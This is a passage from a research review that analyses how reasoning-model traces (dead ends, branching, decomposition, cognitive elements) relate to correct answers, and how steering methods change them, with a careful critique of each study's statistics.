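Selection also failed on another 180 HARP problems, where picking Qwen's shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced its accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data. That might explain very short traces, but a model that had memorized the answers should have got them right, so the cause remains unclear.

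In the second experiment, Feng and colleagues changed the traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and located the first and last dead ends in each. They cut off everything after the dead end and had the model continue from there, eight times per trace. They repeated this with the dead end deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

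| Model and dead end | Kept, % | Deleted, % | Summarised, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.89 | 29.42 | 28.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.72 | 23.75 | 22.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.05 | 36.41 | 29.51 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.50 | 27.33 | 25.22 |

Deleting the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt keeps influencing a model after the model backtracks, which is plausible because the attempt is still part of its input. In three of the four rows, replacing the attempt with a summary kept most of the gain, so a brief record that an approach failed seems to reduce accuracy less than the full working does.

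Some of the gain probably comes from the choice of traces, since all 240 had ended in a wrong answer. A model might continue well or badly from the same point, so going back to an earlier one gives it another chance, whatever text the deletion removes. A fair control would delete equally long passages that were not dead ends, but Feng and colleagues do not report one. They also made no deletions in traces that ended correctly, where a dead end may have helped by ruling something out.

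The result doesn't contradict Qin and colleagues, who found that training a small model on solutions with wrong turns and corrections improved its accuracy. Learning to recover from a mistake can help a model even if it would do better without the mistake in its trace.

*ARBOR* (2026), a later study, found less harm from dead ends. Dropping a branch or a subgoal used up many tokens but left the odds of a wrong answer about the same. The model usually reached the answer anyway, either by returning to the abandoned branch or by another path. The subgoal result suggests that a model can leave one part of a decomposed problem unfinished and still recover.

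*ARBOR* did find harm when a model had a complete correct solution and then tried something else. Between a sixth and a third of the failing traces had contained a correct solution, and most of these gave a wrong answer or ran out of budget after the further attempt. Yet such attempts were far more common in traces that ended correctly, with an odds ratio for wrong answers of 0.08. A model can only abandon a correct solution after finding one, so abandoning it can be harmful and still be strongly associated with success.

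### Too much branching and too little

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, found that errors also accompany traces with too few branches. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, represents each trace as a tree. It has a language model outline the steps of the trace and match each passage to one or more of those steps. It also labels each passage as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. When the trace returns to an earlier step, the tool adds a new branch there.

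They then trained a graph neural network to predict from such a tree whether the answer was right. For each of five models and four benchmarks, they used 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. Averaged over the models, predictions from the trees were 5.6 points better than predictions from length alone. The gain was 7 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, but less than 2 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

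Jiang and colleagues did not match the right and wrong answers by question, so the network may partly have learned to recognise hard questions. The trees do carry information about the question. When the researchers trained the network to tell which of two benchmarks a tree came from, it was right about 84% of the time.

To see what the network relied on, they extracted the parts of each tree that most influenced its predictions of error. Four patterns stood out:

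- over-branching, with many explorations or checks from a single point
- step redundancy, with too many passages on one step
- direct reasoning, which runs straight to a much later step with hardly any branches
- skipped thinking, which jumps over several steps without working them out

Skipped thinking comes closest to a failure of decomposition, because the outline includes a step but the trace contains no sub-reasoning for it. Jiang and colleagues counted the four patterns in 100 wrong answers from three tasks. Without the same count for right answers, the frequencies don't show how much each pattern raises the risk of error.

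They also used the network to choose among ten answers to each hard LiveCodeBench problem. When the answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the network picked a right one 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for picking the shortest. Those percentages match 40 and 37 problems out of 65, so the lead may be only three problems.

### What follows exploration

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines the order of moves. Its labels come from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied recordings of people solving mathematics problems aloud. GPT-5 assigned every sentence to one of eight episodes: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor or answer. "Monitor" covers short remarks that take stock, such as "let me think".

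Li and colleagues fitted a regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models to predict correctness. Its inputs were the length of the trace, the share of each episode, and how often each episode followed another. The method sets weak coefficients to zero and puts the others on a common scale.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Share of exploring | −0.54 |
| Exploring, then verifying | −0.45 |
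| Exploring, then answering | −0.41 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Exploring, then analysing | +0.31 |
| Exploring, then monitoring | +0.41 |

Li and colleagues take this to mean that exploration helps when the model then reviews its progress or returns to analysis, but fails when the model checks or answers too soon. This is reasonable, but the regression does not control for the question, and models tend to explore more on hard problems. It also has about 75 features for 500 traces, so individual coefficients may be unstable.

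A similar regression gave a different result. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) covers 9,132 traces, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each model and dataset. The best sign of a right answer was a move from applying a method to evaluating the result. The nearest equivalent in Li and colleagues' regression, implementing followed by verifying, is not among the features with nonzero coefficients. The categories are not identical, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any one transition.

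### Easy and hard problems call for different moves

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, derived their labels from the traces instead of choosing them in advance. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks. A program then grouped thousands of common three-word sentence openings by meaning, which produced seven groups. Four commit the model to something (initiating, grounding, inferring and constraining), and three are reflective (qualifying, hypothesizing and backtracking).

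On problems that more than two thirds of the models solved, the share of committal moves exceeded the share of reflective ones by 44.2 points in right traces but by only 7.5 points in wrong ones. On problems that fewer than a third solved, the gaps were 30.4 points in right traces and 34.9 in wrong ones, a difference that chance could explain. Reflection therefore seems to be linked to wrong answers mainly on easy problems. Feng and colleagues found almost the reverse, with review most consistently linked to errors on hard problems, but they used different labels and defined difficulty by human ratings.

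Lee and colleagues also tested how well the labels predict which attempts at a problem are right. They measured the chance that a right attempt scores higher than a wrong attempt at the same problem, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| The model judging its own trace | 0.512 |
| Length | 0.551 |
| Share of backtracking | 0.594 |
| Sequence of the seven moves | 0.701 |

On AIME problems the sequence reached 0.801. All 12 models attempted every problem, so this comparison holds the question fixed but not the model. A classifier using the moves and the opening phrases identified which model produced a trace 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The predictor may therefore be partly recognising stronger models. Feng and colleagues avoided this by calculating correlations within each model.

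Most of what *ReasonOps* labels as backtracking is rechecking a single fact or calculation. A language model put 85.4% of 1,294 GPQA cases in this category. Another 12.8% reopened a subproblem, and only 1.6% replaced the whole strategy. A high count of "wait" is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model is reconsidering how it divided the problem.

### Loops in traces about code

*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) examined traces from two DeepSeek-R1 models that wrote, debugged and translated programs and predicted their output. Three language models judged whether the reasoning in each trace was consistent and moved coherently towards a solution, and people settled the uncertain cases. This gave 2,452 valid traces, which did not necessarily reach the right answer, and 924 invalid ones.

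Invalid traces were longer and contained more design, reflection and recall of knowledge, while valid ones spent more of their steps on checking and writing code. When the smaller model wrote programs, 46.6% of its valid traces went from checking to planning and back to checking, compared with 19.6% of invalid ones. Loops between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution appeared in 56.4% of invalid traces and 15.9% of valid ones.

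Part of this contrast comes from how the traces were labeled. A judge looking for coherent progress will tend to reject a trace that keeps redesigning its solution, so it is not surprising that invalid traces contain more redesign. The comparison also pools traces from different problems.

Yin and colleagues then tested whether prompting for these patterns made programs and answers more often correct. They added prompt instructions that encouraged the loops found in valid traces and discouraged those found in invalid ones. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of task and model, by between 0.2 and 7.0 percentage points. Each half of the instructions, used alone, lowered accuracy in some cases. They acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate the effect of any single pattern.

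In another test, a program stopped the reasoning when it detected one of the bad loops, and the model then had to answer from what it had written so far. This cut token use by 30% to 69%, but accuracy fell in every case, by 1.2 to 7.4 points. Some of the models would evidently have recovered if left to continue. Feng and colleagues instead removed the unproductive text and let the model go on reasoning.

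### Where a split would appear in these labels

None of these five sets of labels has a category for decomposition, so any evidence about it has to come from the most closely related labels. Feng and colleagues include "Let's break it down" among the phrases at which they split a trace, but they label the resulting passage only as progress or review.

| Study | Where a split would probably fall | Nearest result |
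|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An ordinary node that later nodes draw on | In mathematics, right answers went with more steps between problem and answer |
| Jiang and colleagues | The outline of steps | Some wrong answers skipped steps |
| Li and colleagues | Planning or analysing | The share of planning had a small positive coefficient, +0.10 |
| Lee and colleagues | Initiating or constraining ("now we need") | Both were more common in right traces overall |
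| Yin and colleagues | Solution design | Design counts towards the group of actions more common in invalid traces |

The results conflict because the labels cover more than decomposition. A sentence such as "now we need the second value" may introduce a subproblem or just the next line of a calculation. The design label covers both the first sensible division of a task and the fifth attempt to redo it.

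Feng and colleagues came closest to measuring whether a trace combines its parts when they calculated the share of nodes that draw on more than one earlier node. In the example graph, only node 7 does so, by combining the two values. But this measure would count any step that uses two earlier facts, even if the model had not split the problem. They report that this and their other additional measures predicted correctness less well than the failed-step fraction, and mostly only in mathematics.

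A direct test requires a separate label for decomposition. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) uses such a label and reports that decomposition is among the elements of a trace that best predict a correct answer.

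## Decomposition among 28 elements of human and model reasoning

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Shuyue Stella Li, Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues took 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking and looked for them in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models. One element, "decomposition and integration", covers both splitting a problem and joining the partial answers.

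The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a much revised version followed in November 2026. The first version had only a small pilot set of human traces, and the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference version mentions 54. The revision has 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud, enough to check whether decomposition accompanies right answers in people as well as in models.

### Four groups of elements

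| Group | What it covers | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | Properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
| Meta-cognitive controls | Choosing, monitoring and adapting the reasoning | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Reasoning representations | Ways of arranging steps and knowledge | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organisation |
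| Reasoning operations | Actions that build, check or change the reasoning | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

The AIME trace about a hundred ordered numbers contains the four elements that matter most for decomposition:

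- Decomposition and integration appears when the trace asks separately about x₇₆ and x₁₆, then subtracts one value from the other.
- Compositionality means building complex ideas out of simpler ones. The final difference, 41/800, is built from two simpler results.
- Forward chaining means reasoning from known facts towards the goal, as when the trace goes from "25 numbers, none below x₇₆" to x₇₆ = 1/50.
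- Selective attention means focusing on relevant details and ignoring the rest. Here, only the 16 smallest and 25 largest numbers matter.

The first two overlap because the same subtraction could count towards both, so their results are not independent evidence. Li and colleagues, who sorted sentences into eight broader episodes, regard the two taxonomies as complementary. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* uses human categories only as "descriptive templates" for what a trace visibly does, which is also the safest way to read these 28 elements.

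Decomposition already gets a lot of attention from researchers. Li, Kargupta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models. Decomposition and integration was a deliberate part of the design in 52% of them, compared with 9% for backward chaining. However, they found the papers by keyword and warn that the percentages do not represent the whole field.

### Thirty problems for people and models

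The large collection covers 16 text models, each with about 10,600 questions, and one audio model. A set of 18,000 image-reasoning traces, which other models had polished for use as training data, is counted as the eighteenth model. Li, Kargupta and colleagues left out commercial models whose traces are available only as summaries.

The 30 problems written for the comparison with people need no special knowledge. Ten are story problems, which put a calculation into a short narrative. Ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are case analyses, which involve several interests and no single clear goal. The 240 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each solved 5.7 problems aloud on average. Each of 15 text models produced one trace per problem, or 450 in all. GPT-4.1 compared every answer with a reference answer and voted five times on whether it was right. By this test,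 people were right in 507 traces and wrong in 836.

A model's reasoning trace is more comparable to a person thinking aloud than its final answer is. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in traces but only 5.4% of those in the working that models presented with their answers. But people don't say everything they think, so an element missing from a transcript may still have been part of the person's reasoning.

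To label the traces, the researchers gave a language model a definition of each element, signs to look for, examples and a scale of 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) and 2 (present). The model also had to mark the exact stretch of text. The researchers developed these instructions on the pilot set, where two people scored every trace and the lower score counted. The same two people then reviewed the model's labels over several rounds.

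Other studies suggest that the reliability of such labels depends heavily on the categories:

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | People and models, on actions in traces about code | 0.816 |
| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | GPT-5 and the majority of three people, on eight operations | 0.715 |
| *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* | Annotators, on whether a reasoning model's trace was formal or everyday | 0.29 |

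Yin and colleagues labelled fairly concrete actions. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used 84 short passages, and GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64. The categories in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) were more abstract, and agreement was poor until the researchers changed the scheme, which raised kappa to 0.48. Some of the 28 elements, such as "conceptual processing", are at least as abstract as those categories. Decomposition is probably one of the easier elements to recognise.

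Longer traces also score higher on most elements, because there is more text in which to find them. The typical model trace ran to 475 words and the typical human one to 326. The researchers therefore adjusted each score for length:

adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words)

A score of 2 stays at 2 for a trace of 368 words, the median length over all traces, but falls to about 1.4 at 5,000 words and rises to about 2.6 at 100 words. The adjustment uses the logarithm of length because each doubling of a human trace's length added a similar amount to its total score.

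### What right traces contain more of

The table compares the average correct trace with the average incorrect one. The first two numeric columns give the difference in each element's adjusted score, and the last two give the difference in its share of the trace's total score, in percentage points. The length adjustment cancels out of the shares.

| Element | Score, people | Score, models | Share, people | Share, models |
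|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | +0.13 | +0.60 | −0.43 | +1.71 |
| Selective attention | +0.51 | +0.59 | +1.63 | +1.31 |
| Verification | +0.24 | +0.58 | +0.73 | +2.05 |
| Forward chaining | +0.86 | +0.54 | +4.06 | +0.97 |
| Compositionality | +0.63 | +0.50 | +2.63 | +0.63 |
| Decomposition and integration | +0.45 | +0.49 | +1.40 | +0.60 |
| Backtracking | −0.03 | +0.22 | −0.49 | +0.38 |
| Logical coherence | +0.79 | +0.17 | +2.40 | −1.06 |

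In both people and models, right traces contained more decomposition and integration than wrong ones, by nearly a quarter of the original two-point scale. This was the sixth-largest difference among the 28 elements in each group. Twelve elements were significantly more present in the right traces of both groups. Only network organisation, which links ideas through several kinds of relationship, was significantly less present in both.

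These figures pool the 30 problems, so difficulty may confound them. Models used 0.34 points less decomposition on case analyses than on story problems. In the large collection, they also got fewer case analyses right (56%, compared with 72% of story problems). If the same was true of the 30 problems, that explains some of the +0.49. This bias should be smaller for people, who used only 0.08 points less decomposition on case analyses. The figures also pool 15 models of very different ability, so they may partly reflect stronger models using more decomposition.

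Models also checked their work less on the open-ended problems. Their verification score was 0.76 lower on case analyses than on story problems, and their evaluation score was 0.72 lower, while people's scores were only 0.16 and 0.08 lower. Goal management was 0.38 lower in models and slightly higher in people. This may be because reinforcement learning has mostly rewarded answers a program can check, which gives models little practice at judging other kinds of answers.

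### Wrong traces that stay coherent

Some elements are much better predictors of whether an answer is right in people than in models. Logical coherence is the clearest case. People who got a problem wrong often reasoned incoherently, but models rarely did. On case analyses, logical coherence was clearly present in 54% of human traces and 99% of model traces, counting both right and wrong answers.

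The researchers measured how closely each element goes with success by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log[ P(element and right) / (P(element) × P(right)) ] / −log P(element and right)

It is 1 if the element and right answers always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to occur apart. Suppose 40 of 100 traces are right, and an element appears in 50 traces, including 35 of the right ones. Its NPMI is then about 0.53. These are the figures for case analyses:

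| Element | Present, people | Present, models | NPMI, people | NPMI, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | 39% | 65% | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sequential organisation | 25% | 81% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Compositionality | 29% | 74% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Logical coherence | 54% | 99% | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Conceptual processing | 17% | 37% | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Part of the gap comes from the statistic. An element that appears in 99 of 100 traces, including all 40 right ones, scores only about 0.01, because only one trace lacks it for comparison. The human transcripts also include some very short attempts, although the researchers removed those of three words or fewer. A person who gives up after two sentences will score zero on most elements and will probably be wrong, which makes every element look like a good predictor of success.

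The gap in decomposition between right and wrong traces was about the same size for people and models, so the contrast between the two groups is mainly about coherence. That contrast still matters for anyone who judges a trace by reading it, because a well-connected argument is weak evidence that a model is right.

It is also weak evidence that the argument is sound. In an example from the November 2025 version, the task is to explain why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. One person explained in 166 tokens that both missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the black and white counts no longer match. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens. It mislabelled the colours along the diagonal and concluded that the black and white counts balance but a "parity" based on row and column numbers does not. That parity is the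 same as colour, so the argument contradicts itself, although it is correct that the dominoes cannot cover the board.

### Looking before solving

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also examined the order of the elements. They linked two elements in a trace if one followed the other, contained it, or covered almost the same text. For each type of problem, they then built two sequences of seven elements. The "typical" sequence follows the most frequent links, and the "successful" one follows the links with the highest NPMI.

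On less structured problems, successful sequences began with selective attention, which means picking out the relevant features of the problem. Models most often began with forward chaining instead, building a solution before working out what mattered. In the November 2025 version, successful traces on diagnosis problems went from selective attention to ordering the steps and drawing on knowledge of the field, and then to forward chaining.

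The difference is less clear on the 30 shared problems. For case analyses, the successful and typical sequences share six of their seven elements, for both people and models, and none of the four sequences includes forward chaining. Half the links in the two successful sequences join elements that occur at about the same point in the text, so those links are weak evidence of which element came first.

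None of the four sequences includes decomposition and integration, although all of them include compositionality. Correct traces may well contain more decomposition, but on these problems it was not among the elements that best distinguished them from incorrect ones.

### Turning the sequences into instructions

The researchers then had models follow the successful sequences. For each type of problem, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the sequence into instructions for carrying out each element on that type. The instructions ranged from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas, where every option has a serious drawback. The researchers added the instructions to the problem and compared the model's answers with its answers without guidance.

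The tests covered 15 models and 11 types of problem, with 50 problems per model and type. Each model had originally got half of its problems right and half wrong. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Type of problem | Five strongest models | All 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Story | +7.2 | +5.1 |
| Rule-using | +9.2 | +2.5 |
| Decision-making | −0.8 | −5.1 |
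| Troubleshooting | +5.2 | −2.7 |
| Diagnosis and solution | +4.4 | +0.7 |
| Case analysis | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Design | +2.0 | −2.7 |
| Dilemma | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Logic puzzles | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| Factual recall | +6.8 | +1.7 |
| All types | +5.3 | +0.9 |

Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3% for the five strongest models (three Qwen3 models, OpenThinker-32B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). The middle five barely changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points on average. DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 13.1 points. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that following a plan with several phases is itself demanding, so the disruption hurts small models more than the plan helps them. The guidance also required the final answer in a fixed JSON format, which small models may have got wrong more often.

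The headline result is a gain of 9.7 points for the strongest models on ill-structured problems (case analysis, design and dilemmas), but it depends heavily on dilemmas. On the other two types, the average gain was 5.2 points, slightly less than the 5.9 points on well-structured problems (algorithmic, story and rule-using). Over all 15 models, the gains were 4.4 points on ill-structured problems and 2.6 on well-structured ones, a difference within the margin of error. The paper's text gives the well-structured gain as 1.6, but the figures for the three types average 2.6.

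Selecting equal numbers of problems that a model first got right and wrong can also create a false gain. If a strong model that gets any problem right 80% of the time retries 25 of each, it will get about 40 of the 50 right without any guidance, and so seem to improve. A weak model with a 20% success rate would seem to get worse, dropping from 25 right to about 10.

This probably affected the November 2025 version. Most of the changes it reported are multiples of 4%, which is the effect of one problem if the baseline is exactly the 25 original right answers. The same five models improved by an average of 14% relative to that baseline, or from 50% to about 57%. In the revision they scored 59.0% without guidance, which suggests the researchers collected new unguided answers, although a change in grading could also have raised the figure. If the answers are new, the revision's gain of 5.3 points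 is much better evidence.

### Pattern or prompt?

The experiment compares guidance only with no guidance. The guided models received a description of the problem type, several hundred words of advice and a required answer format along with the sequence of elements. Any of these could have changed the result.

The advice alone might explain much of the gain on dilemmas. The advice is to list the options, the people affected, the firm constraints and the irreversible consequences, which is useful in any order. The 6.8-point gain on factual recall also suggests that the prompt has a general effect, since these questions mostly require memory.

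The grading could also favour guided answers. Dilemmas have no correct answer, so a judge model compares each response with a reference. In the November 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the guidance and the references for such questions. If the revision kept those references, guided answers may have scored better partly because they covered the points Claude tends to cover. This objection applies less to the gains on story and rule-using problems, because far more of those problems have definite answers.

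Small details of a prompt can matter. In the November 2025 version, every model scored zero on design problems when given guidance, and the researchers excluded those problems from the results. A zero for all models looks more like a fault in the prompt or the grading than a failure of reasoning.

A stronger test would keep the advice but shuffle the order of the elements, or build the instructions from the typical sequence instead of the successful one. It would also need a version that adds or removes only decomposition. The seven elements in the dilemma prompt do not include decomposition and integration. The closest is compositionality, which the prompt explains as combining competing considerations "without losing the distinct role of each one".

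## Experiments that change which reasoning pattern a model uses

Counting how often a letter appears in a word is easy to decompose into writing out the letters, checking each one, and adding up the matches. A model that answers at once may struggle because it receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than as separate letters. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) used this task to check the reasoning settings of six models before its main experiment, on how the design of a web shop influences AI agents.

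Each model answered five questions, such as how many w's are in "waspbewwy", 100 times with reasoning switched off and 100 times with it on. A program and a panel of three language models separately labelled whether each response spelled the word out. On the visible answers, the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.996).

| Model | Spelled the word out, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Gain, points |
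|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.4% | 32.6% | 96.0% | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 76.8% | 100% | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8% | 74.0% | 100% | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The three models that usually spelled the word out even without reasoning had almost nothing to gain from it. The GPT models normally answered in one short sentence, but with reasoning on, GPT-5.4 spelled the word out in its trace in 90% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 77%.

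The inverse relationship between spelling and gain is weaker than Halimeh and colleagues claim when they call it almost perfect. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite spelled out two thirds of the words and still gained more than GPT-5.4, which rarely spelled words out. Most of GPT-5.4's gain also came from one word, "waspbewwy". With reasoning off, it got that word wrong all 100 times but scored at least 90% on each of the other questions.

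The results fit a simple explanation, that writing out a word's letters helps whether the model does it in the trace or in the answer. However, the experiment compared only six models, which differ in much besides spelling. It also switched reasoning on and off rather than spelling, so other text in the reasoning could also have affected accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right every time, including in the 13% of answers where it did not spell the word, so a model may be able to count letters without writing them down.

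### Four ways to find and impose a pattern

Most problems have no such obvious split, so researchers who want to steer a model first have to find out which pattern to encourage.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, had GPT-4o describe the reasoning of three 32-billion-parameter models as pairs of opposites. A program grouped the resulting 4,057 pairs by meaning into six:

- top-down or bottom-up
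- focused or broad
- inductive or deductive
- sequential or parallel
- checking guided by data or by hypotheses
- clarifying iteratively or immediately

They calculated how often answers with each pattern were right. They also trained classifiers to predict which pattern in each pair would suit a question, then prompted the model to reason that way. The six pairs did not include decomposition. They labelled subgoal setting separately, using an older list of behaviours, but did not use it for steering. It appeared in 27% to 34% of answers, with hardly any difference between models.

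*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns that distinguish one model from another. In its method, LOT, a language model lists the differences between two models' traces on the same question. It then labels more traces with these features, and a simple classifier uses the labels to predict which model wrote each trace. When the classifier gets one wrong, the language model proposes more features. On GPQA, the largest Qwen3 model more reliably recalled relevant knowledge and checked that a method applied, while smaller versions often re-evaluated the same facts and reasoned in circles. The paper does not highlight decomposition as a difference between models.

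They then measured how each feature goes with success in the smaller models:

odds ratio = (odds of a right answer with the feature) / (odds without it)

For Qwen3-1.7B, checking a solution against the answer options had an odds ratio of 2.78. The experiment changed the reasoning pattern by having each small model summarise its own trace as a list of steps, then add or remove steps according to the odds ratios. The model then expanded the edited list into a full trace and answered from that.

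Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, used three broad patterns: solving directly, reflecting and verifying, and exploring several solutions. Together these covered about 98% of the traces they sampled from seven models. Decomposition has no separate category, so a trace that splits a problem and solves the parts without reflecting or verifying would probably count as a direct solution. To request one of the patterns, they added a sentence to the prompt.

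Their training method, GPSO, has a model attempt each problem eight times under each of four instructions, these three and an "adaptive" one. The model learns only from the attempts under the instruction that worked best. Training masks the instruction, so the model learns to reason that way without it.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InjectRBP*, steered models paragraph by paragraph. They labelled each paragraph by its opening phrase as one of six moves: stating the objective, progressing, summarising, exploring, verifying or concluding. "Wait" marks verifying, for example, and "Alternatively" marks exploring. None of the six is decomposition. In a new trace, a program draws each move at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous two, and inserts a phrase to start it:

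P(next move b | last two moves c) = count(c followed by b) / count(c followed by any move)

One version, InjectCorrect, takes its counts only from traces that reached the right answer. The other, InjectRLOpt, uses all traces, favours moves that more often led to right answers, and gives less weight to rare sequences.

| Method | Test | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT Encyclopedia, instructions chosen per question | GPQA, three models | 72.7% | 8.3 points |
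| LOT | GPQA, Qwen3-0.6B, 4B and 8B | Each model's original traces | 3.3–5.7% |
| GPSO | Average of four benchmarks, four models | 51.4–74.5% | 0.8–3.2 points |
| InjectCorrect | AIME 2025, Qwen3-14B | 59.33% | 5.34 points |
| InjectRLOpt | AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 55.33% | 8.67 points |

The CoT Encyclopedia figure is the largest gain across five benchmarks, and the smallest was 2.5 points. Each InjectRBP figure is the largest of 16 results, from four models on four benchmarks. InjectCorrect raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average but lowered it in six cases, while InjectRLOpt raised it by 2.3 points on average and lowered it in two. On AIME 2025, a gain of 8.67 points means 13 more correct answers over five runs. InjectCorrect's largest gain is smaller than the unsteered model's standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs.

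### How easily a model's pattern changes

A model's default reasoning pattern can depend on details of its training, such as the answer format, that have little to do with the problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with free-form answers and once with multiple-choice versions of the same problems. The multiple-choice model wrote concise answers and considered several approaches early. The free-form model followed one path and checked it repeatedly, writing "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model.

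Changing the answer format shifted the reasoning patterns by up to 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d), while changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge shifted them by less than 0.2. The paper does not recommend either format, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model's usual patterns are always the best ones for the task.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing one of the first tokens in a trace, for example from "Okay" to "Let" or "To", produced large differences in length and accuracy. The experiments used distilled models, which learn from traces written by other models. The distilled models' choice of strategy also depended on irrelevant wording rather than the structure of the problem.

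Reasoning models often don't follow direct instructions about their reasoning. Chen and colleagues asked models to begin their traces with "I am a large language model." Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so on more than half of 198 GPQA questions, and both barely passed half. A prompt that asks for top-down reasoning may therefore change the trace less than intended, and any gain in accuracy could come from something else in the prompt.

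This is why Chen and colleagues edited summaries instead. Summarising and rewriting a trace could change accuracy by itself, so they also tested traces expanded from unedited summaries. Traces expanded from edited summaries were significantly more accurate. However, the comparison doesn't control for the extra chance to think about the problem that a model gets when it edits its summary. For Qwen3-1.7B, summarising reduced accuracy so much that even the traces from edited summaries did worse than the originals.

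Other researchers change the model's internal activity while it writes. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), strengthening one internal feature associated with conversational surprise raised accuracy on Countdown, a number game, from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped about 4 points more than other random features, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the model. The researchers suggest that the feature works partly by encouraging behaviours such as verification, backtracking and subgoal setting. Decomposition may therefore contribute to the gain, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

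*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) describes a related method that suppresses unproductive reasoning. The method's largest gain was 17.5%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the AMC23 mathematics contest.

### Choosing the best pattern after the fact

Wang and colleagues support their claim that default patterns are not optimal with a score they call "best", which takes the highest accuracy that any pattern reached on each question. This score would beat the score of any fixed pattern even if the choice of pattern made no difference.

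Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every question, whatever the instruction, and tries each question four times under each of three instructions. If F(k) is the chance of at most k right answers in four attempts, the expected score of the best instruction is:

¼ × Σ (1 − F(k)³), for k from 0 to 3 ≈ 0.705

Picking the best-scoring pattern on each question would thus raise a score of 50% to about 70% by luck alone. Choosing the pattern using one set of attempts and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

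GPSO's final scores don't have this problem, because they come from new questions and the trained model gets no instruction. The doubt there is whether choosing patterns caused the gain or whether more training did. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the model without parts of the method, and the fair comparison is between versions that all had the same penalty for drifting from the original model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was:

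| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pattern instructions | 44.8% |
| Several patterns, learning from all of them | 46.5% |
| Several patterns, learning only from the best | 45.2% |

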